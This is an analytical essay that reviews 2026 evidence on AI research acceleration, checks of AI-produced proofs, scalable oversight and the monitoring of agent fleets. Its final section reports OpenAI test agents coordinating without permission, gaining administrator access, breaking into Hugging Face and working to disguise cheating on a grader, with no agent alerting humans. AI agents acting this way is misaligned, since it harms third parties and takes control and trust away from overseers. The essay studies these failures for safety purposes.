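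The authors changed their minds less about how soon superintelligence would follow the superhuman coder. In *AI 2027*, it arrives nine months later. In December 2025 Lifland still gave a 30 per cent chance that the gap would be less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would be less than three years. Kokotajlo did not trust the model much, though he trusted it more on dates than on the speed of takeoff. He accepted later dates mainly because the model gave them, despite a strong intuition that full automation of coding was no more than five years away.

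### How the scenario's 2025 compared with the real one

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July more data had come in, and a preliminary analysis raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. The speed-up of research was also behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They now estimate that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start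 of the scenario.

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* fits into a single year would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65 per cent grade can't be applied to the multiplier, because the grade is based mostly on predictions about things like test scores and revenue. A company could meet all of those predictions without AI doing much of its research.

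The authors' forecasts then moved earlier in small steps. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They subtract 1 from the speed-up to get the gain, estimate how long the gain takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and programmers work five times as fast. The method made the authors somewhat more confident but changed their dates only slightly.

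This speed-up was hard to measure reliably. By early 2026, more and more developers were declining to join trials that required them to do some of their work without AI. Those who took part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the measured speed-up was likely too low.

There was also evidence that AI was improving faster, though not necessarily because AI was doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented these models without AI help. To estimate a multiplier, someone would have to find out from inside a company why its models were improving faster.

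### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

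The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results under different assumptions.

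| Estimate | Rate since October 2025 (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, so the comparison would understate its real progress. The tests use well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world usefulness. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on more and more of the tests.

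Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that anyone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. This matters for a common objection to *AI 2027*, that no single company would get far ahead before others noticed, because many companies release models in small steps. In 2026 there were several strong competitors, but outsiders couldn't see the acceleration clearly until METR had access to the unreleased models.

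METR then considered how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause it. When progress first sped up in late 2025, factors other than AI probably played a part. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed.

In the interviews, one researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and get running, and that they were willing to try more of them now that AI did this work. Others had AI monitor experiments or take measurements that had been too much trouble before, and some gave agents ten ideas to build and test at once. People still chose the ideas in these examples. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers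 saw signs that this might come soon.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might limit research next. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic also removed that analysis.

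The public can therefore examine the 1.9 figure in some detail, but must largely trust METR on the 80 per cent. Some trust is reasonable because METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and had a colleague review the work of a staff member who had turned down a job offer from the company. But before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

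Even with this access, METR and Anthropic interpreted the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. 凤凰网 reports that both organisations thought the models had probably not crossed it, and that METR thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

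Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra reads the report as showing that Anthropic had already met this threshold.

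### How "about twice as fast" became 1.7

Five days after METR's report, the AI 2027 team used it to revise their forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is close to the 1.72 obtained by adding 80 per cent of the measured increase of 0.9 to the normal rate of 1.

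The team then ran a model that roughly reproduces the trends in *AI 2027*. The model reached the same speed in about April 2027, which would put real progress in November 2026 five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up was a large surprise. Even Kokotajlo, who made the team's most aggressive forecast in August, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

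The five-month lead depends on how one compares the figures, because the 1.7 measures overall progress while the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, as the scenario assumes, an overall speed of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4.

| | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
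| Anthropic, November 2026 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Scenario, January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| Scenario, March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Scenario, September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

On this conversion, Anthropic is roughly on the scenario's schedule, since a steady rise from 1.5 to 3 would pass 2.4 in the autumn of 2026. If it were five months ahead, its multiplier would have reached 4 by October. Timing may explain part of the difference. As 凤凰网 points out, a discovery improves a model's abilities only after the company has used it in training, so the research may already be going faster than one would infer from the scores. The comparison also depends on METR's uncertain estimate and on the equally uncertain share of progress due to algorithms. It is safer to conclude that the speed-up had caught up with the scenario, after being behind it in the February grading, than that it was five months ahead.

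METR and the scenario also use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, including months in 2025 when its staff already had some help from AI, while the scenario compares OpenBrain with an imaginary company that has no AI help. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic slightly in 2025, the multiplier by the scenario's definition would be somewhat higher than 2.4.

### Why the authors again expect a superhuman researcher in 2027

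After the METR report, the update's authors all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this milestone as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

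Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which do not all agree.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated continues | Late 2027 |
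| Growth in productivity, as Anthropic's staff report it, continues | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date also needs the most caution. The AI Futures Model produces many possible histories, and the authors discarded those that did not reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Few reached it, so the February median comes from histories to which the same model had given a low probability three months earlier. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, they got a later date, because the speed-up in the typical history that reached 1.7 had been growing faster than those two figures imply. They had not yet reached a firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

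In the typical run that the authors kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That would put it ahead of the scenario's Agent-2, which is at the 25th percentile in January 2027. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, which is some evidence that the model overestimates AI's research taste. But most of the simpler methods still give 2027, and several of them leave out any further acceleration from automation. These methods don't depend on the unusual runs, but they assume that recent trends will continue.

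Others who took the METR report seriously were less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also warned that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date substantially.

### The case for a slower 2027

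The AI Futures Project treats the METR report as evidence that AI is automating research and that superintelligence may follow soon. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates these two conclusions. People who expect superintelligence later often argue that AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied only the speed of Anthropic's research, so it did not measure this delay. Newman made a similar point in 2025, using Waymo as an example.

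Tadepalli also considers experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also needs chips to test ideas before it trains its main models. If Anthropic had greatly expanded the compute available for these tests, its staff could have found better methods faster without more help from AI. If AI caused half of the extra speed instead of 80 per cent, the overall speed-up due to AI would be 1.45, and the algorithmic multiplier would be 1.9 instead of 2.4.

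In a podcast published on 27 November, Kokotajlo discussed the same questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on more than expected. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent.

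Erdil attributed the gap mainly to different views of the "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a company's fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The explosion Kokotajlo expects requires this to continue through many tenfold improvements before progress stalls. Erdil gave the example of ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up, and thought the evidence was too weak to make it likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

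Kokotajlo replied that companies were close to automating the whole research process, and that this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thought research would then probably accelerate a great deal and soon overcome present limitations, such as the large amount of data that AI needs to learn something. Erdil's argument matters for the fifty-fold figure because it allows for fast progress that stops early. A doubling of speed in 2026 is compatible with both views. A better test would be whether gains continue once AI has made the easier improvements and the supply of chips is still much the same.

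Both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's would require a serious plan. A 20 per cent chance of such a change within about two years is high compared with most risks governments prepare for.

### The distance from 1.7 to 50

On the same scale, the two algorithmic multipliers are about 2.4 and 50. During a 30-day review, a company would make 72 days' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 2.4, instead of the four years' worth it would make at 50. At the lower rate, a board could still hope to catch up by meeting more often.

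Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much more work AI would have to do. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of 2.4 would require about six times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the real figure for Anthropic at around ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and notes that staff informally report about twelve. Tenfold labour here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many researchers.

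By the same rule, a multiplier of 50 would require 2,500 times as much effective labour, even before allowing for harder discoveries. More copies of a good coding assistant are unlikely to provide this. AI would have to choose experiments much better than people do, or find research that needs far fewer chips. Neither the scores nor the staff interviews in METR's report show that AI has done either.

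If AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast as normal in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, the gain above normal grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If it kept doubling at this rate, overall progress in September 2027 would be about 6.6 times as fast as normal, which corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of about 12. The multiplier would reach 50 in April 2028, seven months later than in the scenario. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on only two uncertain estimates, but it shows that even very rapid growth from the level of November 2026 could miss the scenario's dates.

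Several observations in 2027 would suggest that the gap is closing. Companies could report that AI had proposed, tested and interpreted important improvements to training with little human guidance. Researchers could compare the experiments AI chose with those good human researchers chose before anyone knew the results. If the AI's choices were clearly better, that would be more informative than another rise in coding speed. The case would also be stronger if progress kept accelerating while experiment compute grew no faster than usual, since this would answer Tadepalli's objection and test Erdil's.

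If AI is speeding up its own development, each stronger model should help produce the next one sooner, and the effect should appear at several companies and on new tests that current models find hard. A single fast generation could have other causes. METR needed about a year of scores to show that progress had doubled. At a multiplier of 12, a company would make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every month while evaluators waited for the data.

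## 2026: how people check research done by AI

In September 2027 of the scenario, people can't judge Agent-4's research because Agent-4 is better at research than any of them. A milder version of this problem arose in 2026, when AI systems solved research problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, and people had to check the solutions. They did this well in mathematics and fairly well in theoretical physics, but they have much weaker methods for research that has neither a formal proof nor a checkable answer.

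### A proof from 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

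About 10,000 agents working at once reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. A person reading 160,000 tokens a day would need more than 3,000 working years to read it all. Checking the proof didn't require reading it all, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and verify it.

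Lean users write both a theorem and its proof in a precise form. A small program then confirms that every step follows from the definitions, earlier steps or a few basic axioms. It applies the same rules to every author, however clever. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but the program reports it. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the problems, accepts only solutions with no such gaps and no axioms beyond three standard ones.

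Outsiders can therefore check a result without trusting the company that produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Such checks are useful because AI companies often keep their methods private. According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, which had solved three difficult competition problems in 2024.

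Lean's language reference warns that a malicious proof might change how Lean interprets the theorem or attack the user's computer, and it lists unaligned AI among the cases that call for extra precautions. In these cases, someone writes the theorem without a proof in a trusted environment, and a separate tool checks the submitted proof against it. The theorem and everything it depends on must come from a trusted source, or people must check by hand that they mean what was intended.

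### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026), not that the statement is the one the author meant to prove. For Navier–Stokes, the official problem has four versions. A and B say that smooth solutions always exist, and C and D say that a breakdown can happen, with one version of each claim for unbounded space and one for space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That meets the official conditions but doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

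Writing even a well-known problem in Lean requires choices. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a formal version of the problem, has to specify what a rate of change means at the starting moment, when there is no earlier time to compare with, and it uses only times from zero onwards. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* marks as incomplete its formal statements of two other Millennium problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, so proving those statements wouldn't count as solving the problems.

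*CausalSmith* (2026), which describes a system for automated research in statistics, lists several ways formal statements can go wrong: definitions that are too narrow, unproved steps turned into axioms, and conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd is true whatever it concludes, but it is useless because no such numbers exist. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that puts economics papers into Lean, found that mismatches between the formal statement and the paper's were its most common errors, and that checking for them was its main bottleneck. Its reviewers see the paper's statement next to the Lean version, along with a translation back into ordinary notation by an AI that hasn't seen the paper.

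*Paper2Lean* (2026) used AI agents to formalise 494 statements from 20 research papers. Lean accepted every proof, but four human experts found that 21 of the statements, about 4 per cent, did not match the papers. In one case the agents had assumed key facts that they were supposed to prove. If a company relied on 20 results with this error rate, and the errors were independent, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one result didn't mean what the company thought.

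People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the models found that the published theorem was false as written, mostly because it left out a trivial assumption. The team checked the AI's findings by hand and fixed every problem before releasing the dataset. Since AI found so many mistakes that human reviewers had missed, the true error rate in *Paper2Lean* may be higher than 4 per cent.

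These checks are still far easier than checking a whole proof. A person must understand the final theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the intermediate results, because Lean checks that they are enough to prove the theorem. A theorem a few lines long can have a proof many thousands of lines long. The method therefore works even when the prover is far more capable than the reader, as long as someone can state precisely what they want.

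### From a correct proof to one that people understand

A proof checker doesn't show why a theorem is true or how to use it. In October 2026, two computer scientists showed that people can sometimes work this out for a proof they had failed to find.

The proof concerned two problems. In 3SUM, a computer has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, it has to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. In decades of work, researchers had found only slightly faster methods, and they assumed that nobody could reduce the exponents. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

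*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. This refutes the assumption that they could not go below 2 and 3, though the practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The key algorithm came from an internal Anthropic model. An employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input.

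Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They had tried similar approaches without success, but they could understand this one. They presented it more simply, replaced one part of the argument with results specialists already knew, and extended the method to other problems. They also used Claude to help with writing and to check details. An Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean only after they had finished the paper. Later in October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave a shorter proof of the improvement.

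This is good evidence for Leike's claim that people can evaluate work they couldn't have produced. But these were two of the world's leading specialists, working on one result with an AI that wasn't trying to mislead them. They also needed up to five weeks. At a progress multiplier of 50, a company would make almost five years of algorithmic progress in five weeks.

Other mathematicians worried that this work of understanding would fall behind. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which one of them also posted on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After a human breakthrough, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying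 the ideas, until students can learn them from a textbook. The medallists argued that AI companies often rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to explain them properly or credit earlier work.

The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, describes many AI solutions as messy, badly motivated and needlessly complicated. They may be correct and contain important new ideas, but reading them carefully can be miserable, and mathematicians get little credit for tidying up somebody else's discovery. Cohn also argues that people who lack understanding can't tell which question they need answered. A company might have a hundred correct theorems about its training methods and still not know which of them mattered for safety.

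The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed. In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for anyone to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages written over decades. He expected groups of mathematicians to interpret AI results together. This may well work for mathematics, where a proof can go unread for a while without doing harm. People have less time to catch up when an AI company puts a result straight into its next model.

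### When the answer key is wrong

Most research doesn't come with a formal proof, so evaluators often compare an AI's answer with one from a human expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

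Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Two other problems had left some conventions unclear, so the graders accepted more than one answer. The only problem Astra still failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and it depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

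A calculation shows why this happens with very capable models. Suppose the experts' solutions are right 95 per cent of the time, the model is right 98 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The experts and the model will disagree on about 7 per cent of the problems, and the model will be right in roughly 70 per cent of those cases. Anyone who uses the experts' solutions as the answer key will score the model at about 93 per cent instead of 98. If a company also uses the key for training, it will penalise the model for correct answers and teach it to repeat human mistakes.

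The experts could still settle the disagreements because each concerned one calculation that they knew well. A model that is more accurate than the experts checking it can therefore help them see which answers to recheck. But if the model and the expert make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody has a reason to recheck them.

Other physics tests share *TheoPhysEval*'s problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert regrading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks. A correct number also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, so *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems based on published physics research, requires derivations. The models' remaining failures there include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

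Chandra and colleagues also tested only the last stage of research, after somebody has turned a broad question into a specific calculation. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focused on details that physicists found uninteresting, and were bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they got stuck. Chandra and colleagues couldn't measure this, and note that other researchers may have had different experiences. Without an answer key for interesting questions, it is hard to tell how much of this is bad taste and how much is just taste that differs from a physicist's.

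### Weaker judges and stronger models

If a result has neither a proof nor a known answer, somebody has to judge the argument for it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for attempts to make this work when the judge is weaker than the system it supervises. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the system.

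"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between the overseer and a stronger system and gives each an Elo score, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). The weaker player therefore wins 24 per cent of the time when the gap is 200 points, 9 per cent when it is 400 and 1 per cent when it is 800. A model's oversight score rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Models below that range are too weak to play properly, and extra ability above it no longer helps.

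Engels and colleagues tested this idea on a version of Nim, a simple strategy game, and then on four games for language models: Debate, a search for backdoors in code, a war game, and Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. They also studied chains like the one OpenBrain relies on, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

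A longer chain has smaller gaps but more steps that can fail. The table illustrates this trade-off with the Elo formula. It assumes that overseeing is easier than deceiving by 400 Elo points, that the steps are equal, and that every step has to succeed.

| Steps in the chain | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
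| 5 | 48% | 33% |

In this example, doubling the gap reduces the chance of success from 58 to 33 per cent, even with the ideal number of steps. Engels and colleagues mostly estimated lower rates for their own games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, a chain of overseers would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in Debate, 14 per cent in Mafia, 10 per cent in the search for backdoors and 9 per cent in the war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

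These figures don't apply directly to research. The games have clear winners, and the stronger player is always trying to beat the overseer, whereas an AI researcher may be honest. A company can also repeat an experiment or ask for more evidence. But the large difference between Debate and the other games suggests that the success of oversight depends heavily on the kind of task, so a method that works for arguments about facts may fail to catch hidden flaws in code.

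In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people assessed answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods tested gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* also re-examines earlier, more encouraging experiments and suggests they worked partly because the human judges knew things the models didn't. That knowledge gap shrinks as models improve.

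Replacing the people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, since the twelve leading models tested on SoundnessBench in 2026 were too optimistic about research proposals. AI reviewers did find real mistakes in the Annals dataset, which is more encouraging. But people could confirm what those reviewers found, and the reviewers had a published theorem to compare each statement with, which a judge of a new research proposal doesn't have.

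### Code written by AI in AI companies

Code review is the closest that most AI companies come to the checking in *AI 2027*, but they have published little about how well it works. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they used Claude for about 60 per cent of their work, yet more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of it. They usually supervised the model and checked what it produced, especially when mistakes would be serious. Some worried that if they let Claude write most of the code, they would lose the coding skills they needed to check its work.

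The survey shows that people were still closely involved in 2025, but it doesn't show how many faults they caught. Models have become much more capable since then, which gives staff a reason to check less. A company could measure how well its staff review code by planting faults in it, as in the comprehension audits proposed for AI research.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people stop reviewing every change. Automatic checks would handle whatever they could, AI agents would propose important decisions, and an accountable person would approve or reject them. The paper argues that because there are far fewer decisions than changes, the human workload need not grow as fast as the amount of code. This would leave people with less to review, but it relies on agents to recognise and report which changes involve a decision. An agent that weakened a security check as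 part of a routine repair might never report it.

### Which parts of AI research people can check

Some AI research is close to mathematics. Models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and the 3SUM result came from a new way of doing part of such a multiplication. If an AI proposed a faster method, a company could ask for a formal proof that the answers were still correct and then time the method on its own chips. With these checks, people could safely use work far beyond their own ability.

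Research on training methods is more like the physics problems, because an experiment produces a number that another team can reproduce. The hard part is deciding what the number means. As models become more capable than the people who write the tests, more of the models' apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the tests, and evaluators will need time to investigate each disagreement.

For now, people mostly have to judge claims about a model's aims, or about how it will behave once it has more power, from experiments and arguments. Lean could in principle check a proof that a model never deceives its users, but somebody would first have to define deception in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model, and nobody has done this. Choosing what to study next also takes judgement.

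Even for the parts people can check, time limits how much they can understand rather than just use. Two leading specialists spent weeks on what one 16-million-token session produced. OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 produce that much text in a fifth of a second, though very little of it would need the same attention.

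## 2026: how companies watch large groups of AI agents

OpenAI set up the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem to work together. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of the company's agents had organised themselves without permission, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone on a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' part in the attack until a week after it ended.

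### What the agents did and why

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

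Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the main message board to an agent that had decided its task was impossible. On the evening of 8 July, that agent used a shared internal service to ask other agents for help. More than 50 joined within a few hours, and by 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details left exposed online. The next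 day agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in.

The agents mostly seemed to be aiming for a passing score. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that a grader would also read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed at once. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. An AI classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest point as interested in the grader, although the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

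Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns occasionally changed what they did. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the login details. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered it.

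### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents were doing | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Leaving each other notes and reaching the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Using administrator access that they had gained the day before | A security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they let the test continue |
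| 4–6 July | Overloading the shared service until it failed late on 4 July | On 5 and 6 July OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the service and wiped the board |
| 7–8 July | Building new message boards | OpenAI restarted its tests |
| 11–13 July | Breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
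| 19–20 July | Breaking into OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported that OpenAI's first public statement credited both companies' security teams. The later timeline, however, showed that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had stopped the attack six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

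OpenAI staff knew about a message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate its importance when the company restarted the tests. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because people had seen a warning and decided it didn't require them to stop.

### How the investigators reconstructed it

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

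Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million, a person reading 160,000 tokens a day would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

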